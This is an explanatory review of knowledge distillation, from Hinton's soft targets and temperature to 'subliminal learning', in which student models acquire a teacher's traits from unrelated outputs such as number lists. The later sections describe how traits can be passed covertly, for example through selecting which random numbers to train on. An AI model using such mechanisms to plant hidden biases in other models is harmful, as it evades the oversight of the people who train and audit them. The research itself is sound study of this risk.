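# Dark knowledge in distillation and the hidden transfer of traits between models

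## What is dark knowledge, and how does a student learn it?

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to reduce computation, by training a small student to imitate a large network or an ensemble (several networks whose predictions they average). A distilled student usually beats an identical network that learned from the correct answers alone, so the teacher's outputs must contain information that the correct answers lack. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this information "dark knowledge" in a 2014 talk (the abstract is in *Keynotes*, the programme of the BayLearn machine-learning meeting). Since 2025, researchers have also found that language models can pass on preferences through text that seems unrelated to those preferences, which makes it more important to know exactly what a student learns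 from its teacher.

The method is older than the term "dark knowledge". Rich Caruana and his collaborators published a paper on "model compression" in 2006, and FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge* quotes its abstract. The best models at the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, which were too large for a hearing aid or a handheld computer. Caruana's group trained a single compact model on the ensemble's predictions instead of the true labels. In his own abstract, Hinton calls the paper "widely ignored".

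### Soft targets and temperature

A network that classifies images produces one raw score per class. These scores are its logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. Ordinary training uses hard targets, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Distillation uses soft targets, the teacher's whole probability distribution. The slides of the talk, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Dark knowledge*, give the example of a picture of a dog:

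| | dog | cat | cow | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.009 |

Dividing the logits by 5 amounts to taking the fifth root of each probability and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. (The last row follows the formula. The softened figures on the slides are only illustrative and do not sum to one.)

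At temperature T = 1, the teacher gives "cow" a probability a thousand times that of "car", but both probabilities are so close to zero that the difference between them has almost no effect on the student's training. At T = 5, the ratio shrinks to about four, but the difference becomes large enough to affect training. The student can now learn that this dog looks more like a cow than like a car. This is an example of dark knowledge, the information in the soft targets that the label "dog" does not contain.

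In practice Hinton and his co-authors trained on both kinds of target at once, with a loss in two parts:

L = λ · H(hard target, student at T = 1) + T² · H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's distribution equals the target. The weight λ is small, though according to the slides the hard-target term is important for the best results.

The factor T² comes out of a short calculation, which also connects the method to Caruana's. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logits and tᵢ for its softened probabilities. The gradient of the soft term, before the T² factor, is (pᵢ − tᵢ) / T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. With N classes, and with each network's logits shifted so that they average zero, pᵢ is then about (1 + zᵢ/T) / N and tᵢ about (1 + vᵢ/T) / N. Subtracting gives

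gradient ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

This is proportional to the gradient of the squared difference between the two logits. So at high temperature, matching soft targets becomes equivalent to matching logits, which Caruana's group did by regression. The gradient also shrinks as 1/T², so the loss includes a factor of T² to keep the hard targets from outweighing the teacher's soft targets.

### The first experiments

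Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, first tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained normally, made 146 errors on the test set. A larger one with 1,200 units per layer made 67, helped by jittered copies of the images and by dropout, which switches off random units during training. The researchers then retrained the small network on the original images without dropout, but added the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. It made 74 errors. The soft targets eliminated 72 of the small network's 79 extra errors, even though it was never trained on jittered images.

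Next they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After one adjustment, the student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. It could learn about 3s from other digits because it has an output for 3, and every soft target includes a number for that output. One handwritten 2 on the slides resembles a 0, a 3, a 7 and an 8, while another resembles a 1 and little else. To match the teacher's figure for 3 on thousands of such images, the student has to learn which strokes make a digit look like a 3. It cannot learn how often 3 is the right answer, because 3 is never the right answer in its training set. Its bias for 3, a constant added to the logit for 3 on every image, therefore ends up too low. Raising that bias cut the student's errors over all digits from 206 to 109.

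In a harsher version of the experiment, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, but this fell to 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8, which is where the 87% accuracy on the slides comes from. In both experiments, they chose the size of the correction that scored best on the test set itself, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The main finding still holds, because changing a constant cannot teach a network what a 3 looks like.

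The speech experiments used a version of the acoustic model behind Android voice search, with 85 million parameters. Trained on all the data, it classified 58.9% of the test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. Trained on 3% of the data with hard targets, it peaked at 44.5% and then got worse. With soft targets on the same 3%, it reached 57.0% and stayed there. The hard-target model overfit, scoring higher than the soft-target model on the training frames (67.3% against 65.4%) but lower on the test frames. However, the soft targets came from a teacher trained on all the data, so they also carried information the teacher had learned from the other 97%.

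In a second speech test the team averaged ten such models. The ensemble scored 61.1%, and a single student distilled from it scored 60.8%.

### Regulariser or map of similarities?

Researchers usually explain what soft targets add in one of two ways, both of which were already in Hinton's talk. The first is that soft targets regularise the network, which keeps it from making overconfident predictions and fitting chance patterns in its training data. The second is that they encode similarity between classes, such as a dog's resemblance to a cow or a 2's to a 3.

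One way to separate the two is to keep the softness and scramble the similarities. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) did this in *Born Again Neural Networks* by shuffling the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top choice. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) cite that work as evidence that similarity alone cannot account for the benefit of distillation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher with a target that contains no information because it gives every class the same probability. Across more than 4,000 trained models, this target often produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss. When students did come to resemble their teachers, they disproportionately picked up the teachers' mistakes.

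The evidence for the similarity account is stronger when the student has little training data. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared distillation with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, label smoothing added about half a percentage point whatever the size of the student's training set. Distillation added 2 points when the student had all the data and 25 points when it had a tenth, raising accuracy from 35% to 61%.

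The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because a student that trains on a tenth of its teacher's data has much more to learn from the teacher than one that trains on all of it. With all the data, the student has little left to learn from the teacher, and a regulariser can provide most of the benefit of distillation.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, found signs of both effects inside the networks. They counted the features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that image classifiers used on CIFAR-100. Ordinary small networks used about 71 features per image, while distilled ones used about 60 and their teachers about 59, which is the pruning one would expect from a regulariser. But the distilled networks also shared 170 features with the teachers, compared with 96 for the ordinary ones, so the pruning moved them towards the teacher's way of dividing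 up the images. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the features of distilled image students aligned with the teacher's. Language models may work differently, since their alignment was often lower with distillation than without it.

### Teachers that memorised random labels

Photographs of dogs and cows have real similarities, so experiments on them cannot show whether soft targets depend on similarity between classes. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) used data in which no class resembles another and there is no rule to discover. They scattered points on a plane, randomly assigned each point one of three labels, and trained a teacher until it had memorised them all. A student then trained on 60% of the points and was tested on the other 40%, which only the teacher had seen.

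The student scored about 30%, roughly chance, with hard targets and about 50% with soft targets. In a version with 20 classes, it scored 6% with hard targets and 66% with soft targets.

Neither usual account predicts this. A regulariser helps a network find the pattern in its data, but this data had no pattern. The soft targets conveyed information about the teacher, specifically the function it had learned by fitting a set of arbitrary facts. Each soft target gives the precise value of that function at one point, and enough of them determine the function everywhere, including at points the student never saw.

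In the simplest case, the teacher is a linear model with two classes and d weights, and its single logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each logit the student receives gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights. With d independent equations, the student can solve for the weights exactly and so reproduce every label the teacher memorised. A hard label gives only the sign of the logit, which leaves a wide range of possible weights.

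Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with d = 1,600 and students that saw 80% of the teacher's data. Counting equations puts the threshold at 2,000 memorised items, since 80% of 2,000 is 1,600. The students' accuracy on the 20% they had not seen passed 99% at about that point. Below the threshold, students recover the unseen labels only partly, but can still beat chance. A linear teacher can memorise only about 2d random labels, which sets an upper limit of about 3,200 items here.

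Networks with a hidden layer behave less smoothly. Their students can end up memorising the soft targets one by one, which gives them a little information about the held-out items. If there are enough targets to uniquely determine the teacher, the student may later jump suddenly to 100% accuracy on both seen and held-out items.

Behrens and Zdeborová found a result similar to that of the missing 3s. When they deleted all training examples of one class but left its entries in the other classes' soft targets, the student still did well on held-out examples of that class. When they kept the examples and zeroed those entries, accuracy on the class fell badly. In cases where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, zeroing even the smallest of the 100 entries in each target hurt its performance. The probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong classes, including the smallest, therefore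 carry information the student needs.

The temperature T controls how much dark knowledge the soft targets convey to the student. As T approaches zero, the soft targets become hard targets and lose this detail. As T approaches infinity, they become uniform and no longer indicate even the correct label. Between these extremes, higher temperatures push the student toward copying the teacher's function and lower ones toward fitting the labels.

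Copying the teacher is not always desirable. Behrens and Zdeborová also trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on addition modulo 113, a task with a rule to learn, and stopped training some teachers after they had memorised their examples but before they had learned the rule. At temperature T = 10, students recovered the teacher's hidden examples, in some cases perfectly, and failed on new sums just as the teacher did. At T = 0.1, the teacher had little effect, and students with enough data learned the rule themselves.

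Lanzillotta and colleagues likewise found that higher temperatures help, especially when data is scarce, and that training on the teacher's hard labels loses much of the gain. Mason-Williams and colleagues found instead that raising the temperature made students resemble their teachers less. The conflict may come from differences in training. Behrens and Zdeborová trained students on soft targets alone, while Mason-Williams and colleagues used a loss that mixes true labels with soft targets. As printed, that loss has no T² factor, so a higher temperature also shrinks the teacher's share of the training signal.

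It is unclear how far the random-label result extends to large language models. Behrens and Zdeborová tested GPT-2, an early example, on 6,000 random number sequences, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, where chance is 0.1%. None fully reproduced the teacher, and the paper leaves the teacher's own accuracy blank.

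*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) studied more ordinary text, counting a passage as memorised when a model reproduced its next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. By that measure, distilled models memorised less than half as much of their training data as models fine-tuned in the standard way. Soft and hard targets led to similar amounts of memorisation overall, but hard targets passed on 2.7 times as many of the examples specific to the teacher. This is the reverse of what the random-label experiments would suggest, perhaps because soft targets on real text give a student so much else to learn.

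## How can a student learn a task from outputs unrelated to it?

In all the experiments described so far, the student trained on the teacher's scores for the classes it later had to recognise. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues removed that link in a small digit experiment that accompanied their work on language models. They found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait (a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour) from outputs with no apparent connection to it, and called this "subliminal learning". In the digit experiment, the trait is the ability to read handwritten digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in an appendix, and several other groups have rebuilt the experiment.

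### Learning digits from noise

The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs, which depend on the same hidden layers but play no part in the task. Two copies start from the same random weights, a condition called shared initialization. One copy, the teacher, trains on labelled MNIST digits with a loss that covers only the ten digit outputs. The researchers then feed it images of random noise and record its three auxiliary outputs for each image. The other copy, the student, trains only to match those three numbers on the noise. The researchers then test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs, which have had no training. As Blank and colleagues restate the result, the student gets over 50% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance.

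Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran the experiment 100 times with different random draws. The students averaged 55%, with a low of 26% and a high of 76%. Every run beat chance, but the random draw made a large difference. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in both quantum and classical neural networks.

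This result is stranger than Hinton's missing 3s because the student sees neither digit images nor digit scores. Hinton's student at least saw other digits and the teacher's score for 3 on each of them.

Digit training changes the teacher's hidden layers. The auxiliary outputs depend on those layers, so their values change too, even though the weights leading directly to them do not. To reproduce the new values, the student has to change its own weights, and most of those it can change are in its hidden layers. If these layers come to resemble the teacher's, the student's untrained digit outputs can partly make use of them, because the teacher's digit output weights started from the same values and did not move far.

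Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* ("ghost outputs" are auxiliary outputs) by freezing parts of a student with one hidden layer. The ordinary student reached 75% accuracy. A student that could change only its hidden layer reached 73%, while one that could change only the weights leading to its auxiliary outputs stayed at 8%, the same as an untrained network. Blank and colleagues found that training only the biases also left accuracy near chance, so they do not extend their explanation for language models to this experiment. That explanation relies on a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations.

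A student trained on noise learns what its particular teacher learned, including the teacher's mistakes. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, showed this with teachers that had learned scrambled labels, so that each digit had the wrong name. Their students picked up the scrambled names, which rules out the explanation that noise training makes any network better at digits.

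### Why the first step goes towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the student's first training step. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation for the digit experiment.

Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by Δ from the shared starting point. Let J be the matrix of sensitivities of the auxiliary outputs to the weights, so that each entry gives the change in one output per small change in one weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a loss of half the squared difference, and a learning rate η, the student's first step of gradient descent is

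step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

The product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

Δ · step ≈ η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if JΔ is zero, does not move. The derivation does not require the inputs to be digits. For a batch of noise images, the result is an average of squared lengths, which is also never negative.

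Moving towards the teacher should also lower the student's loss on the digits. In the simplest case, the teacher took a single gradient step, so Δ points in the direction that reduces the digit loss fastest. Any small enough step that has a positive dot product with Δ then lowers that loss. A real teacher takes many steps, so this part of the argument holds only roughly.

### An example with two weights

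Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its task output is w₁ while its auxiliary output is w₁ + w₂. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training on the task moves the teacher to (2, 0), where its auxiliary output is 2.

The student's auxiliary output is 0, which is 2 too low. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the student to (0.2, 0.2). The dot product of this step with Δ is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which matches the formula, 0.1 × 2². The student continues along the diagonal until it reaches (1, 1), where its auxiliary output is 2 and the loss is zero. Its task output has risen from 0 to 1, half the teacher's change, without any training on the task.

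The student gets only half because one number cannot determine which of the two weights the teacher changed. With a second auxiliary output, w₁ − w₂, the student would have two equations for two unknowns and would end at exactly (2, 0). Behrens and Zdeborová's students could recover a linear teacher for the same reason. *zroe1's Shortform*, a forum note that its author calls speculative, reports something similar in the digit network, where the student's last hidden layer gained roughly as many new directions as there were auxiliary outputs.

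Now suppose the student's auxiliary output is w₂ − w₁ while the teacher's is still w₁ + w₂. The student again starts at (0, 0) with a target of 2, but its first step takes it to (−0.2, 0.2) and it ends at (−1, 1). Its auxiliary output then matches the teacher's exactly, but its task output has moved the wrong way. The squared length in the derivation appears only because teacher and student have the same J.

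### What happens over many steps

The theorem does not establish how much the student will learn, because a product that is never negative can still be tiny. It also covers only the first step, and J changes as the student trains.

To see what happens after that first step, Kitkana and Arora computed two gradients at each point in the student's training, one for the loss on the auxiliary outputs and one for the loss on real digits, and compared their directions. The two agreed on about 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.002 of zero. The agreement was therefore weak, but larger than one would expect from unrelated directions. It was strongest early in training, when the student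 was learning about digits fastest.

To test whether this agreement caused the learning, the researchers removed it. Whenever the auxiliary gradient pointed partly in the digit gradient's direction, they subtracted that part before updating the student. Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, but the student still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well. The test is slightly one-sided because they left in place the steps that pushed against the digit task, and the student's digit loss rose markedly. Still, it is good evidence that the student learns digits through a small, steady side effect of its updates that isn't needed for matching the teacher.

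Merely weakening the agreement had a much smaller effect. Kitkana and Arora tried "liminal training", another group's method, which first penalises the student for moving away from its starting outputs and then relaxes the penalty. Accuracy fell only to 49%, because the student caught up once the penalty eased.

Li and colleagues explain why such weak agreement can add up. They ask how a step on one noise image changes the student's digit logits for one real image. If the teacher had taken a single step on that real image, the change would be

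change in digit logits ≈ η η′ M Mᵀ v, where M = W K Aᵀ

The vector v is the push that the digit loss gave the teacher's logits towards the correct label, and η and η′ are the learning rates of the student and teacher. W holds the weights from the last hidden layer to the digit outputs, and A holds the weights from that layer to the auxiliary outputs. The kernel K measures how strongly a weight change made for the noise image alters the hidden layer's response to the real image. The product of v with the change is proportional to ‖Mᵀv‖², a square like the one in the theorem, but for the digit logits instead of the weights.

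Over longer training, the formula gains two terms, one for the drift of J and one for the influence of all the other digit images. Li and colleagues argue that these behave like noise and average out, while the squared term keeps adding up. They assume this averaging without proving it, but their measurements are consistent with it. With shared initialization, the student's steps were noisy but tended towards better digit predictions. With different initialization, they showed almost no tendency either way.

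The formula also suggests why more auxiliary outputs help. It contains the matrix AᵀA, whose rank cannot exceed the number of auxiliary outputs, so with few outputs most of what the teacher learned cannot reach the student. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply as Li and colleagues added outputs, levelled off somewhere between five and ten outputs, and peaked at about 83%.

Using more noise images can partly make up for having few outputs, since each image shows how the teacher responds to a new input. Brockers and colleagues found that a student with a single auxiliary output could reach about 83% accuracy, given enough noise images. With only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, accuracy never rose above about 29%, even when they added more outputs.

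The student learned less about digits when Li and colleagues replaced the noise with MNIST images, still training it only on the auxiliary outputs. It learned even less from images of a single constant value. They attribute this to noise exciting many different hidden features, which makes K unlikely to be close to zero, whereas real images all excite a similar and narrower set.

### Predicting transfer before training

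Madl turned the one-step theorem into a measurement called "coverage", the cosine between the student's first update and Δ, the teacher's total movement. Computing it requires the starting weights, the trained teacher and the noise, but no training of the student. In the two-weight example, the student that succeeds has a coverage of 0.71, and the student with the mismatched output has −0.71.

Madl computed coverage for 54 kinds of noise and then trained students on each. The rank correlation between coverage and final digit accuracy was about 0.95, where 1 would mean that ranking the 54 kinds by coverage and by accuracy gave the same order. Other candidates predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of −0.36 for the size of the first update and −0.13 for the improvement in matching the auxiliary outputs. A student can thus imitate the teacher very well on the noise and still learn little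 about digits, as the two-weight example suggests.

Such correlations can have other causes, so Madl also varied coverage directly by mixing two kinds of noise while holding their overall strength constant. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

Madl also predicted the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. One of the five had only fine detail, with no broad patches of light and dark. Madl had expected it to work poorly because digits are smooth shapes, but its coverage of 0.056 implied an accuracy of 81.5%, and the students scored 82.5%. Madl's explanation is that recognising digits depends on edges and strokes, which are fine detail. This result refines the explanation by Li and colleagues, in that noise need not excite everything as long as it excites what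 the teacher's training changed.

Coverage applies less widely than these numbers suggest. The theory behind it assumes the teacher's weights have changed little during training, and the approximation gets worse the longer the teacher trains. In a small transformer that classified images, the rank correlation was only 0.45, and for some traits of language models the score is useless.

### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

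Several of these papers treat shared initialization as a requirement. Li and colleagues call it a strict prerequisite because their student scored 9.5% when it started from different weights than its teacher. Madl's students also stayed at chance when their teachers had started from different weights.

Brockers and colleagues disagree, and their experiments are more precise on this point because they replaced one part of the student at a time. With new random weights in either or both of its hidden layers, the student learned less efficiently but still learned to read digits if it had enough auxiliary outputs. Transfer depended on the output heads, the final sets of weights that turn hidden activity into outputs. New random weights in the auxiliary head largely prevented transfer, and new random weights in the digit head prevented it entirely, however many auxiliary outputs the student had.

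Transfer occurred even when the student and teacher had different architectures and shared only their heads. The student could have one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or could be a convolutional network, a different design for processing images. But it needed roughly similar capacity to the teacher. Students that were too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones fitted the noise without learning anything general.

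The two-weight example shows how this can work if the formulas for the outputs represent the heads and the student starts at (−3, 5) instead of (0, 0). If w₁ + w₂ is the only auxiliary output, the student already matches the teacher's value of 2, so its weights don't change and its task output stays at −3. With w₁ − w₂ as a second auxiliary output, the student ends at (2, 0) wherever it starts. Shared starting weights make up for what the auxiliary outputs leave undetermined, and enough outputs leave less undetermined. But if the student's formulas differ from the teacher's, no number of outputs will help, because the student solves the wrong equations.

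This also accounts for the failures that Li and colleagues and Madl observed. A student with entirely different starting weights has both a different head and different hidden layers, so those experiments cannot show which difference caused the failures. The theorem cannot show this either, because without shared initialization it neither guarantees nor rules out that the student will move towards the teacher.

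Shared initialization is not always enough. Brockers and colleagues gave the student and teacher identical starting weights and widened the last hidden layer. Beyond a certain width, the student's accuracy collapsed, mainly because its auxiliary head drifted away from the teacher's during training. Freezing that head prevented much of the collapse.

Brockers and colleagues expect their account to apply to language models, where a single head produces every word, but they have not tested it on them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between language models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model.

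### Is this dark knowledge?

The hidden transfer of traits involves dark knowledge in a broad sense because, as in ordinary distillation, the teacher's outputs contain information that the correct labels do not. The two differ in what a student needs to use that information.

When a teacher gives a picture of a dog a higher score for "cow" than for "car", any student with the same list of classes can learn from that, whatever its weights or design, because the list fixes what each number refers to. This is why an ensemble of ten speech models could teach a single model, and a large network could teach a small one. An auxiliary output has no such label. Depending on the student's head, a value of 2 could mean that w₁ + w₂ should be 2 or that w₂ − w₁ should be 2, and only the student whose head matches the teacher's gets better at the task. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*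 (2026) similarly argues that a student language model must share the structures through which a bias changed the teacher's outputs to recover that bias from them. The paper concludes that shared initialization is necessary. Brockers and colleagues' results contradict this for the digit network, but they fit the more general point about shared structure well.

The experiments with random labels fall somewhere in between. Like students trained on auxiliary outputs, the students in these experiments learned from many precise values of the teacher's function, not from similarities between classes. But Behrens and Zdeborová tested the same outputs they had trained their students on, while the digit student has to transfer what it learns from one set of outputs to another. It can do that only if both of its heads are compatible with the teacher's.

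## How do traits pass between language models through unrelated text?

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. A language model uses one head for both the numbers it writes and the animals it names, whereas the digit network had separate heads for its two sets of outputs. Later papers repeat the experiment on models with public weights.

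### The number-sequence experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed these steps:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
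3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the prompt about cats. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained "cat".

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in the original experiment removed between 23% and 38% of the number data. The remaining lists have no obvious link to the teacher's favorite animal. In one example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a teacher that preferred owls received the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and replied with the same five numbers in two new orders. Yet students trained on such lists often name the teacher's favorite animal, sometimes with replies like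 "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

### How sampling preserves small differences in probability

The student in this experiment trains on hard targets, since each number is a single draw from the teacher's probability distribution. Many draws together give a lot of information about that distribution, even though each one gives very little.

Suppose that loving cats raises the teacher's probability of writing a particular number from 1.0% to 1.2%. Ten thousand lists of ten numbers contain 100,000 draws, so that number would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000. The standard deviation of the count is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 200, which is about six standard deviations.

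The student picks up such differences through ordinary training. Its loss on a sampled number v is −log p_S(v), where p_S is the student's probability for v. Averaged over draws from the teacher's distribution p_T, this becomes

average loss = Σᵥ p_T(v) · (−log p_S(v)) = H(teacher, student)

which is the soft-target loss at a temperature of 1. Sampled text therefore pushes the student in the same direction as soft targets on average, but with added noise. The noise matters more for small differences, because halving the gap in probability quadruples the number of draws needed to detect it. In real lists the teacher's distribution also changes with the preceding numbers, so the student usually gets only one draw from each distribution.

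Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, give an idea of the cost. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and then trained students on the teachers' number lists. With the teachers' probabilities as targets, 90,000 lists were enough for the students to answer 23.5% of such prompts in French. With sampled numbers, a student needed 4.5 million lists and peaked at 17.0%. (This student also had a different kind of teacher and different LoRA settings, so sampling may not account for the whole gap.)

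In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. When its student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, but training on sampled words explained none of it. Sampled text did improve a skill that students already had. After training on 11,000 answers that a teacher good at counting letters gave to unrelated instructions, students counted letters correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%.

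### Soft and hard targets compared

Tang and colleagues tested both kinds of target on Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. For hard targets, they fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists from those teachers. Each student had a matched control trained on lists from the original model. They measured transfer as the difference between the probabilities the student and its control gave to the animal.

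In the soft-target experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probability distribution for the next token at every position. The researchers screened out any text that mentioned animals. Preferences transferred more consistently, and with less training, than they did with number lists. A few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. The comparison with number lists does not isolate the effect of soft targets, because the training text was also different and most of the teachers had learned their preference in another way.

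Soft targets can also pass on a trait more directly, because they include the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position, even in a text that has nothing to do with bears. A student can learn a preference from those probabilities, much as Hinton's student learned about 3s from the scores for 3. To test how much this matters, Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal names from the loss. Transfer fell sharply, but not to zero, when teacher and student came from the same model. It almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes.

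This would be expected if soft targets carry a preference both in the entry for "bear", which is ordinary dark knowledge, and in the entries for unrelated words, which pass it mainly to students closely related to the teacher. But some words related to bears may have stayed in the loss, so the unrelated words may contribute less than they appear to.

With number lists, the student never sees the teacher's probability for "bear", and its relation to the teacher matters much more. The table shows the results for Pythia models of one size:

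| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

More than 5% of runs would rarely beat every control by chance, so even the weak effects in the last two rows are real. However, the medians include only runs that beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. The contrast was smaller in OLMo, where 86% of same-model runs beat every control (median rise 9.6 points), compared with 37% (median rise 2.5 points) when initialization and training data both differed.

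This may be why Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a result that Dubiński and colleagues restate. Transfer can also be weak because of just one of the two models. Tang and colleagues paired snapshots saved during Pythia's original training and found that some were good teachers but poor students. The product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close together the snapshots were, explained 95–98% of the variation in transfer.

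### Which numbers carry the preference?

The simplest possibility is that the teacher writes some numbers more often than usual. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. They then took lists from the original model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those frequencies, which removed any information in their order. The new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. When the researchers reassigned the frequencies to other numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six tests, so it matters which numbers become more common.

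The Pythia figures probably overstate the role of frequency, because the teachers in those tests wrote barely more than one number per reply, so there was little order to disrupt. The artificial lists contained about ten. Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues separately found that, in larger models, shuffling numbers between replies sharply reduced transfer, a result Tang and colleagues restate. The signal in those models seems to depend more on where each number appears.

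Two other proposed explanations are more specific about which tokens carry the signal. One is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of a number such as "087" also raises that of an unrelated word such as "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued when they left entangled tokens out of the training data. They pointed instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Leaving these out of the loss removed most of the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

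Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They estimated whether each number in a set of uniformly random numbers would push a small Llama model towards or away from naming elephants, then trained the model on the set. When they left the 27% most "anti-elephant" numbers out of the loss, the model named elephants 80% of the time, compared with 17% before training. The effect came from many numbers, and the numbers that worked best differed between models. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that a preference can come entirely from the choice of which numbers to train on.

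In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe tested whether transfer relies on meaningful connections between those numbers and the animal, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on meaningful connections, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This suggests that accidental features of the weights can link animals to numbers, although the researchers tried only one version of the test and cannot show that such features account for most of the transfer in a normal model.

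*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that number lists often promote traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. If the links between numbers and traits were entirely accidental, there would be no reason for lists from a lion-loving teacher to promote tigers. Nief and colleagues also noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. Tang and colleagues found no such spillover in Pythia, where the target animal gained 29 to 47 points while nine other animals together lost one or two. One possible explanation for these differing results is that the student recovers something meaningful inside the teacher through its accidental effects on the numbers.

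### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt about cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generated gives the student a similar vector.

They measured both vectors on number prompts:

teacher's vector = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

student's vector = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before it)

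The first line uses the original model throughout, and the second uses the neutral prompt throughout. As the student trained, its vector turned towards the teacher's. When a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the cosine between its vector and the teacher's stayed near 0.1.

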